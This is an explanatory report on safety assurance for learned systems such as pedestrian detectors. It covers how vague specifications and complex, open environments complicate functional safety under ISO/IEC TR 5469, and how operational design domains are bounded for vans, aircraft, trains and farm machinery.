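# Complex environments and vague specifications in the safety assurance of learned systems

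## What safety assurance needs from a specification

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a technical system is safe enough for a stated use. The methods engineers have long used for railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft controls begin with a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must do and under which conditions. Learned systems are hard to fit into these methods because at least part of their behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Developers usually choose a learned system for tasks whose rules they cannot write themselves, such as recognising people in camera images, and a complete specification for such tasks is also hard to write.

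In January 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 8.4.1 of the report covers two conditions that make a learned system hard to assure: an environment too complex for people to describe fully, and a specification that starts out vague. Technical reports contain guidance and no requirements, but the safety specialist Peter Ladkin notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts and other outsiders treat such documents as the profession's view of how things should be.

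### From hazard to validation

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. Its vocabulary comes mainly from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art, so the definition of safety includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

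A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. An example is automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which brakes without the driver when a pedestrian is in the car's path. It is needed when a car approaches a crossing and the driver has not noticed a person stepping off the kerb. The moving car is the hazard, and the hazardous event is the car reaching the person before it has stopped. A hazard analysis and risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe the collisions would be, both in intended use and in misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The gap between that risk and the tolerable level determines how much the braking function has to reduce the risk.

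Some requirements follow directly from physics. Suppose the car must stop from 40 km/h, which is 11.1 metres per second. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the braking distance is v²/2a, or 7.7 metres. If 0.3 seconds pass between detection and full braking, the car covers another 3.3 metres, so the system has to detect the pedestrian at least 11 metres away. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², that distance rises to almost 16 metres. The requirement therefore needs a statement of the conditions in which it applies. For the whole system, that statement is the operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the conditions under which the system is designed to work safely. These figures are illustrative, but an engineer can trace each one back to the hazard and forward to a component and a test.

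Verification checks the system against its specification, for instance whether the car really detects the test dummy at 16 metres in the wet. Validation checks whether the system meets the real need, which is that fewer people get hit. A brake can pass every verification test and fail validation because the specification left out children running from between parked cars. It can also fail in the other direction, by braking hard for a shadow on a motorway and causing a rear-end collision. (Machine-learning developers use "validation" for something else, a check during training that the model has converged. TR 5469 includes a note on the confusion.)

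In conventional software, engineers map each risk from the hazard analysis to one or more countermeasures and try to keep these from interfering with one another. They can then check each countermeasure separately, which provides much of the confidence in a conventional safety case.

### Where training data replaces the written statement

In a typical emergency brake, ordinary software can apply the brakes, while a neural network finds pedestrians in the camera image. Developers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like. They collect labelled images and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to lower that score. According to clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469, the choice of training data together with the loss function replaces a formal specification of behaviour. What the specification would have stated is then implicit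 in the data.

Suppose the detector misses a woman under a large umbrella. In rule-based software, an engineer would look for a wrong or missing statement, but a learned detector has no such statement. The data may contain too few umbrellas, or some of the labels may be wrong. The loss function may penalise a missed person no more than a badly placed outline. Training may also have failed to pick up the pattern even though the data were fine. According to the technical report, what is in the data is "likely learned, but not always perfectly".

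Fixing the problem is also difficult. The team can add umbrella images and retrain, but retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input, and the new version may be worse at detecting wheelchair users. Clause 9.2.2 describes this problem as non-separability. Data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, and nobody can test the influence of each measure separately. Evidence gathered before the retraining therefore no longer clearly applies to the new version.

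The heading of clause 9.2.1, "Non-existence of an a priori specification", slightly overstates the problem in this example. The requirement "detect every pedestrian in the path at 16 metres or more" exists, and a tester can sample situations and count how often the system complies. But the chain of smaller statements beneath it is missing, and a reviewer would need that chain to see why the system should comply in a situation that nobody tested. The requirement also depends heavily on what "pedestrian" means.

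A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why the meaning of "detect" matters. An experimental Uber vehicle hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. In Ladkin's account, the sensors had registered her and the bicycle as an obstacle, but the system's classification kept changing and resetting during the five seconds before the impact. The car had therefore detected that something was there without reliably identifying what it was. Uber had disabled the braking system installed by Volvo, the manufacturer, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A better definition of "pedestrian" would not have fixed everything that went wrong.

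Three standards now cover different parts of safety assurance for road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and systematic faults, and ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken but the function is not good enough. These insufficiencies matter for systems with cameras, lidar or radar. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system itself. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers following ISO/PAS 8800 should derive the AI safety requirements from the functional requirements, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, definitions of the input space, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation. That last source is available only once the system is running, so the list of requirements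 cannot be complete at release.

### The argument of clause 8.4.1

People often use AI systems in conditions that they cannot fully analyse or describe. Learned systems are attractive here because they produce their own rules without needing a human description. A team can therefore build a working pedestrian detector without anybody having described the street.

Development may also begin from vague specifications or goals. Both functional requirements ("brake for pedestrians") and non-functional ones ("work reliably in bad weather") can be vague. This hampers assurance because a tester cannot tell whether a borderline result is a pass or a failure. For example, if the car brakes late for a man standing astride a stationary e-scooter, the tester needs to know whether he counts as a pedestrian.

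According to the clause, complexity only worsens the situation. The clause gives no mechanism, but the braking example suggests one. The vague word causes no problem on a test track with a single adult dummy, but in a city centre, with delivery riders, people getting out of taxis and toddlers on balance bikes, each new kind of road user adds another case that the word may or may not cover.

The most far-reaching claim is that a vague specification is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the definition of "safety function" depends on the specification. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 encounters and misses 2 of the 950 people on foot and 10 of the 50 people pushing bicycles or standing on scooters. The miss rate is about 0.2 per cent (2 in 950) if the specification covers only people on foot, but 1.2 per cent (12 in 1,000) if it covers everyone.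 With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the same system would pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

A regulator could set a tolerable risk for the vehicle as a whole without such definitions, by limiting deaths per million kilometres, since a death counts the same whatever the victim was riding. But engineers have to divide that limit among components before there are any deaths to count, and for this they need the definitions. The same task arises under a planned international standard for AI in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), that automated driving may have at most one failure incident per 10,000 operating hours, and that developers must break this figure down across AI subsystems and scenarios. They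 therefore need to agree on the scenarios and on what counts as an incident in each.

### Two routes to completeness

Safety applications need some account of functional completeness, which means roughly that the system's functions cover everything it has to do. Under Clause 8.4.1, developers can seek it by writing an extremely detailed specification, by trying to cover the whole complex environment (for example, with training data), or by combining the two.

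Teams use learned systems for tasks they cannot fully specify, so even a detailed specification will be incomplete. A team could list walkers, wheelchair users, people with prams and people carrying ladders, and still leave others out. Listing the most important cases is still worthwhile because each entry gives a tester something definite to check.

Covering the environment with data still requires written statements. Nobody can say that a data set covers the whole environment without saying where the environment ends, so under clause 9.3.2 of TR 5469 developers bound the operational domain as precisely as possible, even when the specification itself comes from example data. They can define the boundary as a space of possible inputs or as a profile of real-world use. The next clause adds four questions for judging whether test data cover the identified risks. Somebody also has to label the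 images. The labelling instructions, which often no safety engineer reviews, must settle what the specification left vague, such as whether a person on an e-scooter is a pedestrian.

Even with both routes combined, some uncertainty remains. A trained model is often deterministic, giving the same answer for the same image, but its failures look random because the environment has so many states and keeps acquiring new ones. According to TR 5469, this kind of uncertainty lies beyond current functional safety assessments. One possible response, which the clause describes as relatively novel, is to extend the statistics that engineers already use for random hardware failures and for software with a long service record. The analogy is imperfect because a detector that misses a certain umbrella at a certain angle may miss it every time. The chance element is how often that umbrella appears at that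 angle, so a failure rate measured in one city may not hold in another.

### A risk factor without a scale

Clause 8.4.1 and the clauses on verification problems and their solutions, 9.2 and 9.3, give no measure of vagueness or complexity and set no threshold for either. The technical report has a classification scheme, which sorts uses of AI by their role in the safety function and sorts the technology by whether existing standards suffice for it, can be supplemented, or cannot be made to work. A note to the scheme describes complexity and vagueness as highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for turning them into a class. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether a braking system's specification is too vague to proceed, and nothing in these clauses would settle the matter. A measure of vagueness or complexity would have to capture what researchers call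 the semantic gap, the difference between the behaviour people want and the behaviour somebody specified.

Ladkin's paper contains a definition of vagueness that clause 8.4.1 could use, though the paper does not discuss the clause. A domain is precise to the extent that questions about it have determinate real-world answers, and vague to the extent that they do not. A model of a vague domain is also vague, but it can still be accurate. Ladkin's example is a neural network that sorts magnetic resonance scans into normal and anomalous. "Anomalous" has no sharp boundary, yet the network's answers can agree with expert judgement and with what later happens to the patients. For the brake, "Is there a solid object 16 metres ahead?" is close to precise, while "Is there a pedestrian?" is less so, which is a reason to base the braking requirement on solid objects where the sensors allow it. The definition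 does not supply a number, however, and Ladkin leaves open how to connect accuracy to risk, calling that "the big question".

In the paper, Ladkin mainly criticizes how TR 5469 describes an AI system, as a model that holds the knowledge and an algorithm that queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. In that description, the algorithm resembles a software library, and existing standards can often deal with it. Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 in the early 2000s. There the neural network is part of the controller, whose outputs command the aircraft's control surfaces and engines, so wrong outputs can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the technical report's considerations do not apply as they stand to such systems. The criticism is convincing for controllers of that kind, and it would extend to cars in which one network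 turns camera images into steering and braking commands. It matters less for a pedestrian detector that feeds conventional braking software, because that setup fits TR 5469's description quite well.

Ladkin also objects that the technical report leaves both "model" and "algorithm" undefined. This is not quite true of "model", because the published text defines "AI model" as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data. But that definition is broad enough to cover a railway timetable. "Algorithm" is not in the list of terms, and the IEC's vocabulary contains two different definitions of it.

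### The successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a series of technical specifications to follow the report. According to a proposal circulated by the British standards body BSI, the series is needed because existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees.

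The work began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which the two organisations cancelled on 6 May 2024. On the same day they registered Part 1, *Requirements*, and Part 2, *Guidance*. Part 3, *Examples of application*, has since reached the committee-draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text before the final ballot. Its comment period closed in April 2026. The catalogue entries for the three parts show no publication, and BSI still lists TR 5469 as current.

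Part 1 is the one that could change an assessor's work, because it is to contain requirements where TR 5469 has only guidance. According to the German mirror project, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope includes the properties and risk factors of AI in safety functions. Developers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards they already follow. The scope does not mention a measure for vagueness or complexity.

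## Judging how open and complex the environment is

An assessor will need far more evidence for a delivery robot on a city pavement than for a robot arm in a fenced factory cell, even if both use the same camera and the same kind of neural network. Clause 8.4.1 of TR 5469 gives complexity as a reason but no scale for measuring it, so the assessor has to work out how the two environments differ.

Researchers call the pavement an open context. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines this as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to say what the system should do under every possible set of conditions. Openness comes in degrees. Burton and McDermid point out in *Closing the gaps* (2023) that fully automated systems already run in factories and on railways, where the surroundings are relatively controlled. They expect more open environments to become manageable as design and assurance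 methods improve.

Five questions help to place an environment between the cell and the street. The answers below are illustrative.

| Question | Fenced robot cell | Motorway in fair weather | City street |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many conditions matter? | A handful, such as part type and lighting | Dozens | Nobody has a finished list |
| Do they interact? | Rarely, because staff hold most of them constant | Sometimes, as with low sun on a wet road | Often, and several at once |
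| Do people react to the system? | No, the robot stops when the gate opens | Other drivers do | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do |
| Does the environment change? | When the plant manager changes it | Through roadworks and new vehicle types | All the time |
| Can the sensors observe what matters? | Mostly | Mostly, within their range | Often not, as with a child behind a van |

### How many conditions there are and how they interact

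Suppose a team finds 20 conditions that affect a pedestrian detector, such as rain, sun angle and clothing, and divides each into five values. This gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator running a thousand tests per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all, and adding one more condition would raise that to 15,000 years. Rueß and Burton describe a coarser approach, in which n yes-or-no features divide the environment into 2ⁿ cells and the team samples from each cell. Twenty features give about a million cells, and the same simulator could test one sample from each in under 20 minutes. But a yes-or-no feature for rain puts drizzle and a cloudburst in the same cell. Rueß and Burton also consider even this approach prohibitively expensive for many environments of interest.

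The total is a crude measure of difficulty because it treats every combination as a separate problem. If the conditions did not interact, the team could vary them one at a time, and 100 tests would cover every value. But some accidents happen only when several conditions occur together. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a Tesla in autonomous mode that involved four: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

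There are 4,845 ways to choose four conditions out of 20, and each choice allows 625 combinations of values, so a team testing four-way interactions has about 3 million cases to cover. That is manageable, especially as each test run covers 4,845 of them. But the team has to know that no accident needs more than four conditions, and the conditions that combine to cause an accident all have to be among the 20. If the simulator contains only trucks of one height, the team can run every combination without reproducing that crash. An assessor should ask which conditions the developers treated as independent, and why, before asking how many they tested.

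### Reactions, change and the limits of sensors

A pedestrian, unlike a wall, may respond to an approaching car by stopping, hurrying across or waving it on, so the car's own behaviour affects the conditions it must handle. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe how this affects motion planning. A car drives more aggressively if its planning software assumes that other road users will respond to its plan, and more cautiously, mostly reacting to others, if the software's predictions leave that plan out. Recordings of ordinary traffic can't fully show how people will treat either car. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, expect behaviour in cities to change as people get used to automated vehicles. Pedestrians might, for example, step out more readily once they know that the cars always brake.

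Other changes occur independently of the system. A plant manager decides when a new part enters a robot cell and can have the robot tested first, but car makers get no such opportunity before a new kind of scooter goes on sale. Burton and colleagues note that new treatments, bacteria and viruses keep appearing in hospitals.

Sensors may also miss the facts that matter most. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which a car's sensors find similar free space ahead. On a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car can reasonably use that space. On a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, children may be about to cross between parked cars, so the car should drive more slowly. Whether it is a school holiday can matter too, and a camera image does not show that.

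*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, gives assessors a way to rate operating environments from 0 to 5 for diversity and for dynamism. Diversity depends on how many types of element there are (objects, people, other machines, physical conditions, rules) and how much they interact. Level 1 means fewer than five types with negligible interaction, and level 5 means that both the types and their interactions are unbounded. Dynamism combines the frequency, speed and magnitude of change, and at level 5 at least two of these are high. A cell with one robot, one conveyor and one type of part would score about 1 on both scales, while a busy city street would score 5 on both.

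The scores cover only what the system can detect of its environment, which is a weakness in safety work. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends treatment for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It works from 48 variables in the electronic patient record. A doctor also examines the patient and knows the history, and may see that a patient already has too much fluid in the body when the system recommends more. Removing variables from the record could lower the diversity score without making the patient simpler to treat. To guard against this, an assessor can score the environment twice, once for what the sensors detect and once for everything that could affect safety, and ask the developers to account for the difference.

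Sixteen researchers and practitioners evaluated the framework, mainly for usability and usefulness. Their evaluation does not show whether two assessors would give the same street the same score.

### Purpose, context and realization

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), engineers at Bosch, argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that the list of relevant conditions depends on what the system is for and how its developers build it, as well as on the environment. Their "validation triangle" has three corners: the purpose, such as automated motorway driving; the context, such as German motorways in daytime; and the realization, which is the system as actually built.

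In their example, metal structures along the road may matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation is irrelevant as long as no sensor measures it and it doesn't disturb the equipment. If the developers replace the radar with a thermal camera, metal manhole covers, which can cause false radar reflections, become less important. Sun-warmed asphalt and thick winter coats become more important, because they can hide the contrast between a person and the background. The 20 conditions therefore change even though the street stays the same. A test set that represented the street well for the radar car may represent it badly for the car with the thermal camera, so Poddey and colleagues want an analysis of all three corners before anyone relies on statistics.

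Nobody can completely describe a system's context, realization or purpose. The context has endlessly many features and keeps changing. The realization's behaviour emerges from how its components interact, so its developers cannot work it out from the design. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the aimed purpose, which is what people want, from the intended purpose, which is the part they have stated explicitly. People can often say what a car should do in a particular situation, but they can't go through every situation in advance, so they write the purpose in general terms and different readers fill in the details differently.

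Development turns such general statements into more concrete ones, and every step relies on assumptions. For the emergency brake, "avoid hitting people" becomes "brake for pedestrians in the car's path", which assumes that anyone in danger is already in the path. That becomes "detect pedestrians at 16 metres", which assumes a wet road but not an icy one. The team then collects images to train the detector, perhaps assuming that one summer's recordings are enough. If an assumption is false, the new statement no longer matches the old one. Poddey and colleagues call this difference a deductive gap.

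Testing may not reveal the gap, because developers usually derive the tests from the same assumptions. A team that forgot about ice will test the brake on a wet track, and the brake will pass. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence, because it appears to confirm something false. Later work also can't restore what an earlier step left out. If the requirement covers only people already in the path, more images of such people won't protect a child who is about to run into it. The team has to change the requirement. Poddey and colleagues therefore ask developers to state the assumptions behind each step and provide evidence for every assumption.

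Their analysis describes open contexts as infinitely complex, which does little to distinguish a street from a factory cell, because a full physical description of the cell would also be endless. In practice, the two differ in how well their safety assumptions are supported. A fence and a gate switch keep people out of the robot's reach, and an inspector can check both, but nothing comparable supports the assumption that no child is behind a van on the street. A useful measure of openness would be the number of safety-relevant assumptions that nobody can enforce or check.

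### The semantic gap and its three sources

Burton and colleagues trace the semantic gap between wanted and specified behaviour to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the handing over of decisions from people to the system. AI Clinician illustrates all of them. (Poddey and colleagues reserve the term for gaps that open when developers rework a written statement, and call the wider difference a specification gap.)

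Doctors disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so even a panel of experts could not write down the right dose for every patient. This part of the gap comes from the environment. The system widens the gap by sorting each patient into one of 750 states and choosing one of five dose levels for each treatment. It uses only the patient's present state, whereas doctors also consider the history and tend to change treatment gradually. Burton and colleagues think gradual change may be beneficial, but the system's learning method cannot learn it.

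The handover is harder to see because a doctor formally makes the final decision. A busy doctor may accept recommendations without questioning them, in which case the system is no longer just an adviser. A doctor who works out the answer independently each time gains little from the system. An assessor can therefore learn little from the label "decision support" about how much judgement has moved to the machine, and would learn more by observing doctors at work.

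A car without a backup driver has to make every driving decision itself, so its specification has to cover every situation, including those with no fully safe option. It also has to cover judgements that drivers make without much thought. For example, most drivers will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle blocking their lane. A car that always obeys the line may stop unexpectedly and be hit from behind.

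Developers can narrow the gap at each source by restricting routes and weather, confining machine learning to narrow tasks with independent cross-checks, or keeping a human supervisor. Burton and colleagues note that these measures either reduce what the system can do or add components and cost. Developers can also add functions as problems come up, but rare situations keep occurring, and each added function makes the system more complex. A function that narrows the gap caused by the environment can therefore widen the gap caused by the system. According to Ullrich and colleagues, automated cars in the United States have got stuck in wet concrete and failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. A siren detector would help only with the second problem.

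### Difficulties of the task and of the learning method

Rueß and Burton distinguish problems that would remain whatever technique the developers used from problems that a particular learning technique introduces. Deciding whether a car should cross the solid line is difficult for a neural network or hand-written rules, and lawyers would find it difficult too. Burton and colleagues describe a problem of the second kind, in which a network might give an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign. The requirement is clear in that case, but the network does not meet it reliably.

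Tasks on the same street can also differ in difficulty. Burton and McDermid contrast a function that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about the speed limit with one that recognises pedestrians for urban automated driving. Traffic signs follow published designs, unlike pedestrians. A driver can also ignore a wrong warning, whereas the automated car acts on the result. Burton and McDermid use the term "systematic task complexity" for the difficulty of modelling everything that matters to a function and its operating situations. They want regulators to consider, among other things, how confidently anyone can define safe behaviour and how well operators can monitor the system in use. They expect any measure to be relative, comparing a new system with well-understood ones.

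Part of this distinction has a mathematical form. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as the probability that it gives a wrong answer in operation, weighting each input by how often it occurs. They then divide the error into three parts:

total error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

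Estimation error is how much worse the trained network does than the best network with the same architecture, and better training can reduce it. Approximation error is how much worse that best network does than the best possible classifier, and a different architecture can reduce it. Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, for example because two people label the same image differently.

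Suppose a detector is wrong 3 per cent of the time, with 1.5 percentage points due to estimation error, 0.5 to approximation error and 1 to Bayes error. Improving the network can remove at most 2 points. Removing the remaining point requires better data, perhaps by settling whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. An assessor who sees a team training ever larger networks to remove it knows that the effort is misdirected.

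The formula requires a correct answer and a known frequency for every input, and an open context provides neither. It therefore describes the difficulty that remains after people have decided what the system should do and where. The two kinds of difficulty also affect each other. In the radar example, changing the sensor changes which features of the street matter.

### The comparison with licensed drivers

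People get driving licences without a complete specification of good driving. A learner answers some theory questions, drives for perhaps an hour with an examiner, and may then drive at night, in snow and in cities the examiner has never visited. Asking more of a machine can therefore look like a double standard.

The comparison does refute the demand for a complete specification before release. Poddey and colleagues do not make that demand, as they think perfect validity is out of reach and aim for a system without unreasonable risk. But the comparison does not show that a short test would be enough for a machine, because a driving licence relies on a lot of knowledge that the examiner never checks. A learner has lived among people for about sixteen years or more and knows what a school bus, a funeral procession and wet concrete are. Burton and McDermid say that automated systems lack this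 understanding of context. This objection will weaken if driving models acquire such knowledge. Ullrich and colleagues describe Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that generates written causal reasoning, as a first step in that direction.

A licence also identifies someone who can answer for judgements that no rule covers. Burton and colleagues argue that people deserve moral blame for harm only if they controlled the action and understood its likely consequences. A driver usually meets both conditions, but the maker of a learned system may meet neither, because its engineers could not foresee what the car would do in a situation they had never described. Better driving models would not remove this difference between drivers and makers.

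A whole fleet runs the same software. Suppose that software mishandles a situation that arises once in every 10 million kilometres. A person who drives 10,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in a thousand years, so a flaw in how that person handles it might never matter. A fleet that covers 500 million kilometres a year would meet it about 50 times a year. Fifty thousand human drivers covering the same distance would meet it just as often, but they would respond in different ways, and many of them might cope. The cars would tend to repeat the same mistake until somebody noticed it, although a single software update could then correct it in all of them.

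## Drawing the boundary of the operating domain

A team can limit the roads, weather and traffic in which a learned system may operate, even though nobody can describe a whole city to it. These limits define the system's operational design domain (ODD). Developers choose training data to fit the ODD, testers take their situations from it, and operators use it to decide when to keep a vehicle in the depot. An error in the ODD therefore affects the data, the tests and daily operation.

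Car makers have two standards for describing an operating domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503 and still in its first edition, contains a taxonomy (an ordered list of attributes that may matter) and rules for writing statements about those attributes. OpenODD, from the automotive standards association ASAM, puts such descriptions into a form that software can process. Developers can write them as spreadsheets, among other formats. ASAM released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025).

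### A domain table for a delivery van

ISO 34503 sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery covers roads, junctions, and other fixed objects, including traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light, and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The table below applies these groups to an invented driverless delivery van in a business park. As in the earlier pedestrian example, the van starts braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds, then decelerates at 8 m/s² on a dry road or 5 m/s² on a wet one. Its detector reliably finds pedestrians at 16 metres by day and 10 metres at night.

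| Group | Attribute | Inside the domain | How the operator checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped roads of one business park | Position on the map |
| Scenery | Downhill gradient | Up to 1 per cent | Site survey |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet, without ice, snow or gravel | Daily inspection |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None | Notice from the site manager |
| Environment | Air temperature | 3 °C or above | Thermometer on the van |
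| Environment | Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain gauge on site |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 100 metres | Visibility sensor on site |
| Environment | Light | At least 10 lux; below 1,000 lux counts as night | Light sensor on the van |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, vans, lorries | The van's own detector |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the van | Up to 40 km/h, with lower limits at night | Wheel sensors |
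| Everything else | | Excluded | |

Each limit needs a number and a unit, because two people can disagree about whether it is raining heavily. In the concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM gives the example of defining heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with droplets larger than 1 mm. Some rows of the table use a substitute for a condition that is hard to measure. The van has no ice sensor, so the table uses air temperature with a margin of three degrees.

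The gradient row shows how such a list grows. On a flat, wet road, the van stops from 40 km/h in 15.7 metres, just within its detection range. On a wet 5 per cent downhill slope it needs 17 metres, so it can no longer stop in time for a pedestrian at the limit of that range. A team that forgot gradients could test the van on flat roads for months without finding this problem.

The ranges also interact. Taken separately, the rows allow 40 km/h, a wet road and darkness, but at night the detector doesn't find a pedestrian until the van is 10 metres away. At 40 km/h on a wet road, the van would travel 3.3 metres before braking and hit the person at about 27 km/h. The table therefore needs a condition that limits the van at night to 35 km/h on a dry road and 30 km/h on a wet one. With that condition, on a November evening with drizzle, 6 °C and 15 lux, the van is inside its domain at 30 km/h but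 outside it at 35 km/h.

ISO 34503 allows conditional statements as well as plain inclusions and exclusions. Reviewers should check the conditional statements in the table most carefully, because a missing relation between two rows that both look reasonable is harder to spot than a missing row.

The ODD describes the conditions the developers designed the van for, which may differ from those in the business park. ISO calls the real conditions at the place of use the target operational domain, and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain. If the park has frost on 20 nights a year, its target domain extends beyond the van's ODD, and the operator needs a plan for those nights. According to ISO, no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, so the vehicle also needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. The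 standard does not cover how to test the attributes or what requirements to set for monitoring them, so the developer is responsible for the last column of the table.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The bottom row makes the table restrictive, so anything the table does not mention is outside the domain, whereas in a permissive table it would be inside. ASAM gives the example of a blank ODD, which refers to a small taxonomy of roads, traffic and weather but contains no statements about them. The blank ODD allows everything in the taxonomy, including snow, in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

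Permissive mode makes it easy to promise too much by accident. ASAM's taxonomy includes lanes narrower than 2 metres, and a permissive ODD that leaves out lane width would commit an ordinary car to driving in a lane 1.5 metres wide. Restrictive mode can exclude too much. A person on an e-scooter is not in the van's table, so the van leaves its domain whenever one appears, perhaps 30 times a day. The team can test the detector on e-scooters and add them to the table, but it can also add them without testing, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each inclusion.

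*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) explains that OpenODD's modes can apply to the whole domain or to individual attributes. It is sensible to use restrictive mode for any attribute that the hazard analysis shows could affect safety, and permissive mode only for attributes that the team can argue do not affect it. For example, the colour of the office buildings could be permissive if the team has checked that the detector works against all the buildings.

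Neither mode solves the problem of conditions missing from the taxonomy. The restrictive table excludes wet concrete, but no sensor or program on the van checks for it, so the van will drive in. The row for other road users has a similar weakness, because the van can recognise an unlisted road user only through the detector whose limits the table is supposed to state. If the detector labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, the van will keep operating outside its domain.

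ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive in an open context. It asks instead for relative completeness, which means that the ODD must place every attribute of a named taxonomy clearly inside or outside the boundary. A program can check this, but people who know the site and the sensors must judge whether the taxonomy contains the right attributes for a particular vehicle.

### Aircraft, trains and farm machinery

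In aviation, a learned component is usually one part of a much larger system, so a single description of the operating conditions is not detailed enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore uses two levels of description in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD refines them for the "AI/ML constituent", the bounded set of hardware and software that contains the trained model. For a camera system that finds runways, the operational domain might list airports, weather and approach angles. The ODD would add image properties such as blur, raindrops on the lens and the width of the runway in pixels. EASA also expects developers to state where the range of one parameter depends on another, as the van's speed depends on the light.

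Someone has to turn assumptions about the system into data requirements for the trained component. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives for this but gives limited guidance on how to do it. For example, raindrops on the lens have to be matched to an amount of rain in the operational domain. Otherwise, the domain description and the data requirements can each look complete but cover different weather conditions.

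EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data sets. This is hard to reconcile with ASAM's view unless "complete" means complete relative to a stated list, which an applicant would do well to name. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or no human. The comment period ran until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. The paper also cites draft detailed specifications from November 2025, which EASA intends to use to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act.

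A train's route is known in advance, so many attributes in a road taxonomy do not apply. But a train cannot steer around obstacles, and at 100 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², it needs about 480 metres to stop. The domain should therefore include bends, cuttings and trackside bushes that limit the view over that distance. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, builds a domain for obstacle detection on automatic trains from the track, the signals along it, the roads that cross it, points of interest, people and other actors, and the weather. The domain is an ontology, a structured description of things, their properties and the relations between them.

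Wiesbrock points out that ordinary ontologies can express only logical relations. They cannot express "It is warmer in summer than in winter", because it is true on most days but not all. A rule that excluded every cold summer day would be wrong, but leaving out the relation between season and temperature would lose the fact that a frosty July morning is unusual. Wiesbrock therefore adds occurrence probabilities to the ontology. These probabilities matter mainly for choosing test cases.

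Farm machines drive and work at the same time. Felske and colleagues note that the vehicle's motion usually serves the work process, and that driving and working each place their own demands on speed, path and timing. A combine harvester can be driving well within its limits but operating outside its limits for threshing because the crop is too damp. The work also changes the surroundings. The harvester raises dust in front of its own sensors and turns standing wheat, which can hide a fawn, into open stubble.

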